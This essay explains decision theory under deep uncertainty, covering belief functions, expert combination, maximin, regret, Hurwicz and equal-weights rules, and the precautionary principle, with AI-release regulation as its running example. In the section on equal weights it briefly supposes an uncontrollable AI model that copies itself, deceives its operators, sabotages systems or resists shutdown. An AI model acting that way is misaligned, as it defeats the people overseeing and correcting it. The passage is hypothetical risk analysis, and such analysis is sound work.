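| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.001 | 0.997 | 0.25 | 0.499 |

An expert with the triplet [0.25, 0.75, 0] claims to know everything relevant and thinks the outcome is a matter of chance, like a draw from an urn where one ball in four is black. An expert with [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] says she knows almost nothing. A policymaker who hears "25%" from both would miss this difference.

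Lohn applies the same reasoning to the sceptical and concerned groups, whose median forecasts of existential catastrophe were 0.001 and 0.25. The sceptics could have had the triplet [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the concerned group [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. Both groups would then have the same belief in catastrophe, even though their probabilities differed by a factor of 250. They would disagree only about how strong the evidence against catastrophe was and how much they didn't know. Lohn doesn't claim that the groups actually thought this. Their arguments suggest that the concerned group was more certain of catastrophe and the sceptics more certain of safety, but nobody asked them for the numbers needed to check this.

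All these figures depend on the conversion. Dividing C by C + N assumes that the unknown part of the evidence would split in the same proportion as the known part. This is reasonable for a die if the player saw three faces at random, but it works badly when there is little evidence and all of it points one way. For example, the triplet [0.001, 0, 0.999] has very little evidence for catastrophe and none against it, yet it becomes a probability of 1.

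The other common conversion, C + I/2, divides ignorance equally between the two outcomes. It gives [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] a probability of 0.499 instead of 0.25. The two groups could still share a belief of 0.0005, but the sceptics' triplet would have to be [0.0005, 0.9985, 0.001] to give a probability of 0.001 (own arithmetic). On this conversion, anyone who puts the risk at 1 in 1,000 is claiming to have almost no ignorance. A weakness of equal division is that the result depends on how the analyst lists the outcomes. Someone with no evidence gives catastrophe a probability of 1/2 if the list is "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe", but 1/3 if it is "catastrophe", "minor harm" and "no harm".

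### Combining two experts

Suppose expert A is 15% certain of catastrophe and expert B is 20% certain. Before combining their views, an analyst has to decide what the remaining 85% and 80% mean. If they represent ignorance, the triplets are [0.15, 0, 0.85] and [0.2, 0, 0.8]. Neither expert has evidence against catastrophe, so the combined ignorance is 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68. The combined belief in catastrophe is therefore 1 − 0.68 = 0.32, and the plausibility is 1.

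If the remainders represent certainty that there will be no catastrophe, the triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0], and the experts partly contradict each other. The analyst multiplies each of A's weights by each of B's:

| | B: catastrophe (0.2) | B: no catastrophe (0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| **A: catastrophe (0.15)** | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| **A: no catastrophe (0.85)** | 0.17 | 0.68 |

The experts agree on catastrophe with a weight of 0.03 and on no catastrophe with a weight of 0.68. The other two products, 0.12 and 0.17, come from contradictory judgments and add up to a conflict of 0.29. Under Dempster's rule, the analyst discards the conflict and divides the remaining weights by 1 − 0.29 = 0.71. This gives a belief in catastrophe of 0.03/0.71 = 0.042. Ignorance is zero, so the plausibility is also 0.042. Under a rule proposed by the computer scientist Ronald Yager, the analyst treats the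 conflict as ignorance, which gives the triplet [0.03, 0.68, 0.29]. Belief is then 0.03 and plausibility is 0.03 + 0.29 = 0.32.

Experts who say 15% and 20% jointly support 4%, which may seem odd. Lohn points out that Bayes' theorem gives the same figure, and explains that each expert is supplying separate evidence against catastrophe. But an estimate of 15% is evidence against catastrophe only if the starting probability was higher, and the calculation implicitly starts from even odds. If both experts instead started at 1%, and separate discoveries raised A to 15% and B to 20%, then A's discovery multiplied the odds by about 17.5 and B's by about 25. Applying both to the starting odds of 1 to 99 gives about 4.4 to 1, or a probability of 81% (own arithmetic). The experts' stated probabilities are the same in both cases, so an analyst can't combine them properly without knowing where the experts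 started.

The analyst can also discount the experts. If she considers each only 30% reliable, she multiplies their certainties by 0.3 and assigns the rest to ignorance, which gives [0.045, 0.255, 0.7] and [0.06, 0.24, 0.7]. The conflict shrinks to 0.026, so the choice of rule hardly matters. Belief is 0.078 by Dempster's rule and 0.076 by Yager's, with plausibilities of 0.58 and 0.59. But the 30% is the analyst's own judgement, and it now affects the result more than the combination rule does.

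Both rules assume that the experts' evidence is independent. People who study AI risk read many of the same papers, so combining their views with these rules counts the shared evidence more than once. If ten people each draw a belief of 0.2 from one report and have no evidence against catastrophe, Dempster's rule gives a combined belief of 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 0.89 (own arithmetic). When experts have interpreted the same evidence differently, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, a kind of weighted geometric average. For the two discounted experts it gives [0.052, 0.248, 0.7], which lies between their views. Pooling ten identical triplets this way gives the same triplet.

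### Zadeh's doctors and Pearl's sandwich

In 1984 the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh published the best-known objection to Dempster's rule, and Sentz and Ferson give his numbers. One doctor says a patient has meningitis with probability 0.99 or a brain tumour with probability 0.01. Another says concussion with probability 0.99 or a brain tumour with probability 0.01. The only diagnosis they both allow is a tumour, with a weight of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Dempster's rule discards the remaining weight, which falls on conflicting diagnoses, and divides 0.0001 by 0.0001. The combined belief in a tumour is therefore 1, although both doctors thought it very unlikely.

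A defender of Dempster's rule can answer that the paradox arises because each doctor gives zero belief to the other's main diagnosis. If both are right to rule those diagnoses out, only a tumour remains. But real doctors can seldom rule out a diagnosis completely. If the analyst treats each doctor as 90% reliable, belief in a tumour falls to about 0.01, while meningitis and concussion get about 0.47 each (own arithmetic). That answer is sensible, but a small change in the inputs has moved belief in a tumour from certainty to about 1 in 100. Yager's rule avoids the paradox without discounting either doctor's opinion. It gives a tumour a belief of only 0.0001 and treats the rest as ignorance, so the patient learns little except that the doctors disagree.

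Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on probability and causation, makes a deeper criticism in *Reasoning with Belief Functions* (1990). He argues that belief measures the chance that the evidence will prove a claim, whereas people making decisions usually want to know the chance that the claim is true. An engineer repairing a circuit needs to know whether a component is faulty, and it may well be faulty even if she can't prove it.

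He illustrates the difference with a sandwich. Mary has made either ham or turkey. Peter, who knows nothing about the sandwich, will guess which by tossing a fair coin, and Paul will win $1,000 if the guess is right. Paul's chance of winning is 1/2. But neither heads nor tails proves that he wins, since the sandwich could be either kind, so his belief in winning is 0. If Mary tells him that it is ham, one side of the coin guarantees a win and his belief rises to 1/2. The same happens if she tells him that it is turkey. Paul would become more confident whatever she said, so he ought to be more confident already. A person who acted on belief in this sense might pay for information that could make no difference, and would violate the sure-thing principle on which Savage's theory rests.

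Pearl also shows that the gap between belief and plausibility can be zero even when a relevant probability is unknown. In his example, a court will condemn one of three prisoners, each with probability 1/3, and a jailer names prisoner 2 as one who will go free. The probability that prisoner 1 is condemned now depends on how the jailer chooses a name when prisoners 2 and 3 are both safe. Nobody knows how the jailer chooses, so the probability could be anything from 0 to 1/2. The Dempster-Shafer calculation gives exactly 1/2 for both belief and plausibility, as if the jailer's habits were known.

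Lohn cites Pearl as a critic who nevertheless agrees that the theory offers "a rich language for describing the evidence gathered". But Pearl immediately added that the methods for turning this evidence into decisions can't use that richness. He would use belief functions to record what experts say, then convert the record into a Bayesian update. For the triplet [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], this means comparing C + I, which is 0.997, with N + I, which is 0.999. These are nearly equal, so the evidence favours neither side, and someone who thought the risk was 1% should still think so. By Pearl's method, the triplet on its own doesn't support 0.25, 0.499 or any other probability.

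Lohn concedes much of this. He says an important shortcoming is that the rules can give strange and conflicting results, and that policymakers should be as sceptical of experts' opinions about the strength of evidence as of their probabilities. Experts' belief figures could be less accurate than their probabilities because experts have had less practice with them, or more accurate if a source's reliability is easier to judge than the truth of its claims. He thinks the main benefit is clearer communication. He recommends that policymakers keep asking for a probability, and also ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and, separately, that it won't.

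Those questions are useful even to someone who never combines the answers. The plausibility figures need more care. Lohn suggests that high plausibility might motivate more aggressive policy on AI, but ignorance about a subject raises the plausibility of every claim about it. If almost nothing is known about AI's long-term effects, the claims that AI will cause human extinction and that AI will prevent it are both highly plausible.

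### Ratings in words

Other risk analysts keep ordinary probabilities and describe the evidence behind them in words. Terje Aven, a former president of the Society for Risk Analysis, holds that "probability has to be removed from the definition of risk". He defines risk as the consequences of an activity together with the uncertainty about them. Probability is then one way to describe the uncertainty, and analysts who use it should also describe the knowledge it is based on.

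Aven and Roger Flage proposed a simple rating for this purpose. An analyst rates the knowledge behind a probability as strong if the assumptions are reasonable, reliable data are plentiful, and experts broadly agree and understand the process well enough to predict it accurately. The rating is weak if the assumptions are crude, the data are missing or unreliable, experts disagree, or nobody understands the process well. Cases in between are moderate. The estimated chance of a large asteroid impact would meet most of the criteria for a strong rating. Any current estimate of the chance of extinction from AI would get a weak rating, whether it was 0.001 or 0.25.

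The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, has separate scales for confidence and likelihood. It rates its confidence in a finding in five steps from "very low" to "very high", based on the quality and amount of evidence and how well the lines of evidence agree. Likelihood terms stand for ranges of probability. "Likely" means at least 66%, "very unlikely" means at most 10%, and "extremely unlikely" means at most 5%. Under the panel's guidance, authors should use likelihood terms only where the evidence supports a probability, and otherwise report confidence alone.

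The panel's 2013 report shows why both scales are useful. The panel estimated how much the planet would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled, and called warming of less than 1°C extremely unlikely, with high confidence, and warming of more than 6°C very unlikely, with medium confidence. Readers could see that the panel was less sure of the upper limit than of the lower one.

Ratings like these are easier to produce than triplets, and they don't require anyone to quantify their ignorance. But they can't be used in calculations, and neither Aven's rating nor the panel's scales include a rule for deciding whether a 5% risk based on strong knowledge deserves more money than a 1% risk based on weak knowledge.

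### When a range doesn't rank the options

A calculation that uses a range of probabilities gives a range of answers. Suppose a government is considering the measure that would halve the chance of a $100 trillion loss, and accepts every probability of that loss from the sceptics' 0.001 to the concerned group's 0.25. On average the measure would save between $50 billion and $12.5 trillion. If it costs $10 billion, it is worth buying at every probability in the range. If it costs $1 trillion, it is worth buying only at the higher probabilities, so the range isn't enough to decide whether to buy it.

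This is different from a tie, because a small discount would decide between options of exactly equal value. Here a 10% discount would only lower the break-even probability from 2% to 1.8%, which is still well inside the range. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this insensitivity to small improvements as the mark of options that can't be compared.

The more fully a range reflects analysts' ignorance, the more often this will happen. Pearl observes that ranges calculated without extra assumptions tend to be too broad to be informative, though they help analysts find where their knowledge is incomplete. In this example, research would settle the decision only if it raised the bottom of the range above 2% or lowered the top below 2%. A government that has to decide before then needs an additional decision rule.

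## Choosing without probabilities

A government that cannot settle on a probability can still compare the possible results of its options. Suppose a regulator must decide whether to permit the release of a new AI model, prohibit it, or stage it by giving vetted users access first and everyone else later. The model may prove benign, misusable (criminals could do serious harm with it), or uncontrollable (it acts against the wishes of the people running it). The table shows how good or bad each combination of decision and model type would be for society.

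| Option | Benign | Misusable | Uncontrollable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permit | 100 | 20 | −200 |
| Stage | 70 | 50 | −60 |
| Prohibit | 0 | 0 | −20 |

The numbers are invented. Staging gives up some of the benefits of a benign model but limits the damage from a dangerous one. Prohibition still leads to a loss of 20 if the model would have been uncontrollable, because another developer may build a similar one anyway.

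If the regulator had a probability for each column, it could calculate the expected payoff of each option. Around 1950, statisticians and economists proposed several rules for choosing an option using only the payoffs.

### Guarding against the worst case

Under maximin, the regulator chooses the option whose worst payoff is least bad. The worst payoffs are −200 for permitting, −60 for staging and −20 for prohibiting, so she prohibits.

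The rule comes from game theory, where it makes good sense against an opponent who gains whatever the player loses. The statistician Abraham Wald extended it to problems without an opponent, and thought it generally reasonable when a statistician has no probabilities to start from. But in those problems, no one is trying to bring about the worst case. Criminals do look for a model's weakest safeguard, but they can't choose which kind of model the developer has built.

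A regulator who follows maximin also considers only each option's worst payoff. Suppose better safeguards cut the loss from staging an uncontrollable model from 60 to 21. She would still prohibit the model, giving up a gain of 70 or 50 in the other two futures to avoid an extra loss of 1. She would do the same if she learned that the model had only a one-in-a-million chance of being uncontrollable.

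The economist John Harsanyi made this objection to the philosopher John Rawls. Rawls had asked what principles of justice people would choose if they didn't know their place in society. He argued that they would follow maximin, and so would want the worst-off to do as well as possible. *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (Harsanyi, 1975) replies that the rule "would lead to absurd decisions". In Harsanyi's example, a New Yorker must choose between a tedious, badly paid job at home and an interesting, well-paid one in Chicago, which he would have to reach by plane. The worst result of choosing Chicago is a fatal crash, so under maximin he takes the tedious job, however safe flying is.

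Rawls had limited the rule to unusual situations. The chooser must have reason to distrust any estimate of the probabilities, must care little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees, and must face intolerable outcomes under the other options. The New Yorker knows that flying is safe and cares a lot about the better job. The regulator may well distrust the probabilities, but a gain of 70 matters to her too. Maximin would suit her better if release offered only small conveniences and risked the end of civilisation. Some defences of the precautionary principle rest on such cases.

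### Regret

In 1951 Savage, who later argued that every choice implies a probability, proposed a rule based on regret that doesn't use probabilities. An option's regret in a given future is the difference between what it yields and what the best option for that future would have yielded. For example, if the model is benign, permitting is the best option and yields 100, while staging yields 70 and so has a regret of 30.

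| Option | Benign | Misusable | Uncontrollable | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permit | 0 | 30 | 180 | 180 |
| Stage | 30 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Prohibit | 100 | 50 | 0 | 100 |

Under minimax regret, the regulator chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest, so she stages.

Unlike minimax regret, maximin can lead a regulator to change its choice because of a benefit it would receive whichever option it chose. Suppose an ally promises help worth 100 if the model proves uncontrollable, whatever the regulator has done. The payoffs in that column become −100, 40 and 80. Staging now pays at least 40, while prohibiting could still pay 0, so a regulator who follows maximin switches from prohibiting to staging. The promise doesn't change how much better one option is than another in any future. It raises every payoff in the column by 100, including the best, so the regrets stay the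 same and a regulator who follows minimax regret doesn't switch.

A weakness of minimax regret is that an option the regulator rejects can still change her choice among the others. Suppose an adviser proposes an emergency programme to build defences against uncontrollable AI, with payoffs of −50 if the model is benign, −50 if it is misusable and 80 if it is uncontrollable. The best payoff in the uncontrollable column rises from −20 to 80, which adds 100 to the other three options' regrets there. The largest regrets are now 280 for permitting, 140 for staging, 100 for prohibiting and 150 for the emergency programme. The regulator therefore switches to prohibiting, although the payoffs of staging and prohibiting have not changed. If she had only two options, minimax regret would favour staging over prohibition, and the emergency programme over prohibition.

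The statistician Herman Chernoff considered this kind of reversal a very serious objection. A defender could answer that the emergency programme is relevant even if nobody adopts it, because the regulator could have used it to avoid the disaster and so has more to regret. But then a company or campaign group could change the decision by proposing an option it knows the regulator will reject. Analysts still use regret widely, including to compare strategies across thousands of simulated futures, so they need to choose the list of options with care.

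### Weighing the best case against the worst

Someone who finds maximin too gloomy could take the best case into account as well. The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a way to do this in 1951, in a three-page note that *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) describes. The regulator picks an optimism weight *w* between 0 and 1, and gives each option the score

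*w* × (best payoff) + (1 − *w*) × (worst payoff).

Permitting scores 300*w* − 200, staging 130*w* − 60 and prohibiting 20*w* − 20. She should prohibit if *w* is below about 0.36, permit if it is above about 0.82, and stage in between. If *w* is 0, the rule is the same as maximin.

To find her own *w*, she can imagine an option that pays 100 in one future and 0 in another, when she has no idea which future will happen. If the smallest guaranteed payoff she would accept instead is 30, her *w* is 0.3 and she should prohibit. If it is 40, her *w* is 0.4 and she should stage. Few people could answer precisely enough to be sure whether their *w* was above or below 0.36.

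Hurwicz's rule does not account for which future an outcome belongs to, or how many futures turn out well. The emergency programme's best payoff is 80, against 70 for staging, and its worst is −50, against −60, so it scores higher than staging at every value of *w*. But it is better than staging only if the model is uncontrollable. It is worse by 120 if the model is benign and by 100 if the model is misusable.

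Hurwicz and the economist Kenneth Arrow later proved that this is hard to avoid. They assumed that preferences are consistent, and that an option at least as good as another in every future ranks at least as high. They also assumed that the ranking doesn't depend on which future brings which payoff, or on whether someone describes a future as one possibility or splits it into two with identical payoffs. Anyone who accepts these assumptions must be indifferent between two options with the same best and worst payoffs.

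Suppose one option has a payoff of 70 in one future and −60 in the other two, and another has −60 in the first future and 70 in the other two. Merging the two futures with matching payoffs leaves each option with one payoff of 70 and one of −60, so the options must rank equally. Staging has payoffs of 70, 50 and −60. It can't rank below an option with one 70 and two −60s, or above an option with two 70s and one −60. Since those options rank equally, staging must rank equally with both, and its middle payoff of 50 makes no difference.

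On this understanding of ignorance, the regulator has no reason to think "benign or misusable" is more likely than "uncontrollable" just because it covers two columns. To make the middle column count, she has to say how much weight it deserves, which looks very much like giving it a probability.

### Equal weights

The simplest way to do that is to give every future the same weight. This rule is named after the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, and in effect treats the futures as equally probable. The average payoffs, which depend on every number in the table, are −26.7 for permitting, 20 for staging and −6.7 for prohibiting, so the regulator chooses staging.

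The result also depends on how she divides up the futures, as it did when an analyst gave each outcome the same probability. Her choice can therefore change even if she learns nothing new about the model. Suppose her staff split "uncontrollable" into four futures, depending on whether the model first copies itself to other computers, deceives its operators, sabotages other systems or resists being shut down. If the payoffs are the same in all four, the average over six futures is −20 for staging and −13.3 for prohibiting, so she prohibits. If they instead split "benign" into six futures, according to which industry benefits most, the average over eight futures is 52.5 for permitting and 51.25 for staging, so she permits.

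Probably nobody would consider all those futures equally likely, but a regulator who defends equal weights on that ground is relying on a judgement of likelihood, which the rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Why no rule meets every condition

The mathematician John Milnor compared these four rules in *Games Against Nature*, a 1951 RAND memorandum that appeared in a book in 1954. He listed ten conditions that a reasonable rule might satisfy, and proved that the equal-weights rule is the only rule that satisfies a particular five of them. That rule breaks another condition on the list, so no rule can satisfy all ten.

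Economists and philosophers have since disagreed about which condition to give up. In *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, Gustafsson (2022) defends equal weights by arguing that every plausible rule is sensitive to how people divide up the futures. He relies on the condition that an option ranks higher than another if it is better in at least one future and no worse in any. The regulator can test rules against this condition by comparing careful staging with a careless version that scores 40 instead of 50 if the model is misusable. The two versions tie under maximin, minimax regret and Hurwicz's rule, so all three fail the test. The table combines this condition with three of Milnor's.

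| Condition | Maximin | Minimax regret | Hurwicz | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A payment that doesn't depend on the choice doesn't affect it | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Adding an option doesn't change the ranking of the others | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Splitting a future in two doesn't change the ranking | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| An option better in one future and no worse in any ranks higher | No | No | No | Yes |

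Gustafsson's proof needs only small numbers. Suppose option A pays 2 in one future and 1 in another, while option B pays 1 and then 2. With no reason to think either future more likely, the regulator should rank A and B equally. Now split the second future in two and add option C:

| Option | Future 1 | Future 2a | Future 2b |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 1 |

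If neither splitting a future nor adding an option matters, A and B still rank equally. C is the same as B except that the payoffs in futures 1 and 2b are swapped, so B and C also rank equally. A and C must therefore rank equally. But C has a higher payoff than A in future 2a and the same payoff in the others, so C ought to rank higher.

The regulator has to give up at least one of the assumptions behind this contradiction. Gustafsson thinks the regulator should drop the assumption that splitting a future makes no difference. He still wants a principled way to divide up the futures, and considers treating two futures as different whenever some possible option would have different results in them. He admits this would probably produce an enormous number of futures.

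### Using some knowledge of the probabilities

These rules assume that the regulator knows nothing about how likely each future is. In practice she will have test results and experience with earlier models, which may rule out some probabilities without singling out one.

The statisticians Joseph Hodges and Erich Lehmann suggested in 1952 that a decision-maker could use her best estimate of the probabilities but limit how much she could lose. Suppose the regulator's best estimate is 80% for benign, 19% for misusable and 1% for uncontrollable. The expected payoff is 81.8 for permitting and 64.9 for staging. If she refuses any option that could lose more than 100, she rules out permitting and chooses staging. How low she sets the limit depends on how much she trusts her estimate.

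Two economists at Tel Aviv University, Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, proposed a rule for someone who has a set of probabilities. She works out an option's expected payoff under every probability distribution in the set and gives the option the lowest result:

score = the minimum, over every distribution *P* in the set, of the sum of *P*(future) × payoff in that future.

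She then chooses the option with the highest score. This rule is equivalent to maximizing expected utility if the set contains a single distribution, and to maximin if it contains every possible distribution.

The rule explains the usual choices with Ellsberg's urn. In each pair of bets, most people choose the one with the higher minimum chance of winning.

To apply the rule to the release decision, assume for now that benign and misusable are equally likely, and call the probability of uncontrollable *q*. The expected payoffs are then

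- permit: 60 − 260*q*
- stage: 60 − 120*q*
- prohibit: −20*q*

Suppose the regulator accepts every value of *q* from 0.001 to 0.25, a range borrowed from the sceptical and concerned forecasters' median probabilities of existential catastrophe. All three options do worst when *q* is 0.25, where permitting scores −5, staging 30 and prohibiting −5. She chooses staging because its worst score is the highest.

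The same rule applies to the $1 trillion measure that would halve the chance of a $100 trillion loss. With a 25% chance of the loss, the government expects to lose $25 trillion if it does nothing and $13.5 trillion if it buys the measure, including the measure's cost, so it buys the measure.

Gilboa and Schmeidler supported their rule with a theorem like Savage's, showing that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions chooses as if she had a set of probabilities and judged each option by its lowest expected utility. They replaced Savage's sure-thing principle with a weaker condition, under which mixing each of two options with the same fixed payoff doesn't change which one she prefers. If the added payoff varies between futures, her preference may change, because the payoff can act as a hedge. For example, a regulator who knows that the ally will help if the model proves uncontrollable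 has less to fear from that future, and may reasonably take more risk.

The most pessimistic distribution in the set can determine the choice by itself, which is a harder problem. If the regulator extends her range to include a *q* of 0.7, the lowest expected payoff falls to −24 for staging and −14 for prohibiting, so she prohibits. Consulting one more expert could therefore change the decision, just as adding one more option could under minimax regret.

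### Farber's α rule

Daniel Farber, an environmental lawyer at Berkeley, wanted a rule that officials could use without basing every decision on the most pessimistic model. In *Uncertainty* (2012), he recommends taking a weighted average of the worst and best expected results, with weight α on the worst. A higher α gives more weight to the worst case, the opposite of Hurwicz's *w*, and if α is 1 only the worst case counts. If one model of a policy predicts $10 billion of harm, another predicts $1 billion, and α is 0.5, officials would treat the harm as $5.5 billion.

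Officials have to decide which best and worst outcomes are plausible enough to consider, and how pessimistic to be in weighing them. Farber argues that politicians and the public can understand these three questions, whereas experts' technical analyses can hide the same value judgements. An oversight body such as the White House's Office of Management and Budget could also set standard values of α, so that one agency isn't much more cautious than another without giving a reason.

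Farber applies the rule to climate change and nanotechnology. If unchecked warming might do $1 trillion of harm or none, an official with an α of 0.5 should be willing to spend $500 billion to avoid it. A very optimistic official, with an α of 0.01, might think that warming could bring a benefit of $1 trillion but could also destroy the world economy, a loss Farber puts at $1,000 trillion. That official should still treat doing nothing as a loss of about $9 trillion. (Farber's source gives the loss as $10¹⁶, which is $10,000 trillion and would raise the answer to about $99 trillion.) The best case for nanotechnology might include better cancer treatments and cheap clean water, so he thinks the rule would not justify stopping research but would justify safety studies and limits on uses that expose the public.

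If the regulator uses her range of 0.001 to 0.25 for *q*, Farber's rule leads to staging for any value of α, because staging has the highest expected payoff in both the worst case and the best case. If she has no range and applies α directly to the payoffs in the table, she is using Hurwicz's rule again, and she should prohibit if α is above about 0.64 and permit if it is below about 0.18.

In this table, α acts like a probability. An α of 0.6 gives the same scores as a 60% chance that the model is uncontrollable, a 40% chance that it is benign and no chance that it is misusable. Farber describes α as a measure of pessimism, but the economist Nicholas Stern, whose account he quotes, says it could also reflect a hunch about which probabilities are more plausible. Answering the first two questions also requires judging likelihood. If officials decide that an uncontrollable model is too implausible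 to consider, they delete that column, and even a regulator who follows maximin will stage.

### Break-even analysis

Since the regulator keeps needing some judgement of likelihood, she could ask how exact it has to be. She can work out the probability at which her decision would change, as the factory owner did with the flood barrier.

If benign and misusable are equally likely, staging beats prohibiting when 60 − 120*q* > −20*q*, or when *q* is below 0.6. The sceptical and concerned forecasters' medians are both far below that, so the two groups could agree to stage without settling their disagreement. Staging also beats permitting whenever *q* is above zero, but this depends on the assumption of equal likelihood.

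Without that assumption, the break-even point between staging and prohibiting moves only a little. It ranges from about 0.56, if the model is certain not to be benign, to about 0.64, if it is certain not to be misusable. Permitting beats staging only if the probability that the model is benign exceeds the probability that it is misusable by more than 4.67*q*, which is impossible once *q* is above about 0.18. So if *q* is between 0.18 and 0.55, staging has the highest expected payoff however the remaining probability is divided. If *q* is lower, the regulator also has to judge how much more likely the model is to be benign than misusable. At a *q* of 0.05, for example, she should permit release only if the probability that it is benign is above about 59%.

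The break-even point is only as reliable as the payoffs. If all three losses from an uncontrollable model were ten times as large, the break-even point between staging and prohibiting would fall from 60% to 13%, still assuming that the model is equally likely to be benign or misusable. If they were a hundred times as large, it would fall to 1.5%. Both figures lie between the sceptics' 0.1% and the concerned group's 25%, so the regulator would again have to decide which group to believe.

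## The precautionary principle

Governments often have to decide about a hazard before scientists have shown that it is real. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives the example of asbestos. Regulators disregarded the danger while its link to lung disease was unproven, and by the time researchers proved it, it was too late to prevent much of the damage. The precautionary principle is a response to cases like this. Kaivanto's *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (2025) traces it to West Germany in the 1970s, where officials were dealing with acid rain and pollution of the North Sea. The principle now has more than twenty definitions.

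### Harm, evidence and remedy

The philosophers Per Sandin and Neil Manson showed that most of these definitions have the same three parts: how bad the possible harm must be, how much evidence of it there must be, and what someone must then do. The table lists these parts for three well-known versions.

| Version | Harm | Evidence | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio Declaration (1992) | Serious or irreversible environmental damage | Less than full scientific certainty | Governments may not use uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures |
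| Wingspread statement (1998) | Any harm to health or the environment | Cause and effect not fully established | Precautionary measures, with the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity |
| Brent Blackwelder (2002) | Significant damage to health or the environment | Uncertainty about the damage or its likelihood | No activity until evidence shows that the damage will not occur |

Governments adopted the Rio Declaration at a United Nations conference. A group of about 35 scientists, lawyers, officials and environmentalists wrote the Wingspread statement at a meeting in Wisconsin. Kaivanto calls the version by Blackwelder, an environmental campaigner, "super-strong".

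Suppose a few small studies suggest that a new pesticide kills bees. Under the Rio version, a government can't cite the weakness of the studies as a reason to do nothing, but it can still decide that a ban would cost too much or that the bees would recover. Under the Wingspread version, someone should take precautions even if the bees would recover, and the manufacturer must provide evidence of safety. Under Blackwelder's version, the pesticide stays off the market until science shows that it will not harm bees. Read literally, this requires certainty. That is stricter than the highest standard in American courts, proof beyond reasonable doubt, which corresponds to a probability between 99% and 100%.

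None of the three texts specifies how much evidence there must be that the harm is possible. Several disputes described below are about this omission.

### Delay, proof and prohibition

People who argue about the precautionary principle often conflate three claims: that uncertainty doesn't excuse delaying precautions, that developers must prove their products safe, and that a risky activity must stop.

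An official who accepts the claim about delay can no longer argue for waiting until the science is settled, but she can still reject a measure as useless or too expensive.

The burden of proof determines who has to produce evidence. A manufacturer has a reason to test its product if it must prove safety, but a reason not to if critics must prove harm, because the results could only help the critics. A manufacturer who meets the required standard of proof can go ahead, so how restrictive the rule is depends on how high that standard is. The legal scholar Alessandra Arcuri has suggested sharing the burden. Critics would have to offer some evidence of serious or irreversible harm, and the manufacturer would then have to supply information about the product before getting approval.

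Prohibition is only one possible precaution. A government worried about a pesticide could restrict it to certain crops, require monitoring, or approve it for two years at a time. Similarly, someone could accept that uncertainty about AI's risks is no excuse for delaying precautions, and conclude only that developers should report accidents. Some developers have taken on part of the burden of proof by applying stronger safeguards when they cannot rule out that a model has a dangerous ability.

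### Irreversible and catastrophic harm

Sunstein is one of the best-known critics of the broad versions, but he has defended two narrower ones. His 2006 article *Irreversible and Catastrophic* argues that when a harm can't be undone, society should be willing to pay to keep its options open until it knows more.

Suppose a regulator must decide whether a company may publish an AI model's weights, which cannot be recalled once they are out. Publication would bring benefits of $100 million if the model's safeguards hold, and a loss of $300 million if criminals can remove them, which she thinks is 20% likely. Publishing now is worth $20 million on average, so a simple expected-loss calculation favours it. But suppose a year of testing would show whether the safeguards can be removed, at a cost of $10 million in delayed benefits if the model is safe. Waiting is then worth 0.8 × $90 million, or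 $72 million, because she can refuse publication if the tests go badly. Keeping that option open is therefore worth $52 million more than publishing now. Waiting is the better choice whenever the chance of failure is above about 3% (own arithmetic).

Waiting is less valuable if the tests are unlikely to reduce the uncertainty, or if the delay itself does irreversible harm. Patients can die while regulators study a new drug, for example, so the principle doesn't always favour caution.

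Sunstein has proposed several versions of the principle for catastrophes, and Farber (2022) orders them by strictness in *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis*. The mildest only requires regulators to take highly unlikely catastrophes into account. A stricter version also requires them to add a margin of safety, much as people buy insurance, with the size of the margin depending on its price. The strictest is maximin, which requires them to identify the worst case and try to eliminate it. Sunstein thinks this makes sense only sometimes.

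The philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to specify when the strictest version of the principle is justified. He adopted Rawls's three conditions for maximin and added that the threat must be credible. In his example, option A brings either $100 or being shot, and option B brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Someone who knows nothing about the probabilities, and doesn't much need the extra $50, should choose B. Gardiner thought that climate change and genetically modified crops both met his conditions. Sunstein observes that the crops now look like a dated example, which suggests that it is hard to apply the conditions confidently to a new technology.

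### The objection that it forbids everything

Sunstein argued in 2005 that what he called the strong precautionary principle leads to paralysis. If regulators had to prevent every possible risk to health or the environment, however speculative, they could not permit a new pesticide that might be harmful. They also could not ban it, because farmers might return to an older one that poisons farm workers.

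Defenders reply that hardly anyone proposes a principle that any risk can trigger. They also point to past cases, such as asbestos, where regulating would have done far less harm than failing to regulate did. But the objection shows that a usable version of the principle must account for the harm that precautions cause.

The philosopher Daniel Steel built this into his version through a requirement of proportionality, which has two parts. *Consistency* means that a version of the principle may not recommend a precaution that it would also count as too dangerous. *Efficiency* means that regulators choose the cheapest precaution that passes this test. They first decide which harm they want to avoid, then look for the lowest standard of evidence that still leads to consistent advice.

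A standard of "any conceivable harm" would rule out both pesticides. Regulators could raise it to "a known mechanism and some supporting data". If the danger to farm workers meets that standard and the danger to bees doesn't, they can permit the new pesticide without contradiction. If both dangers meet it, they have to raise the standard again or find another remedy, such as protective clothing for workers.

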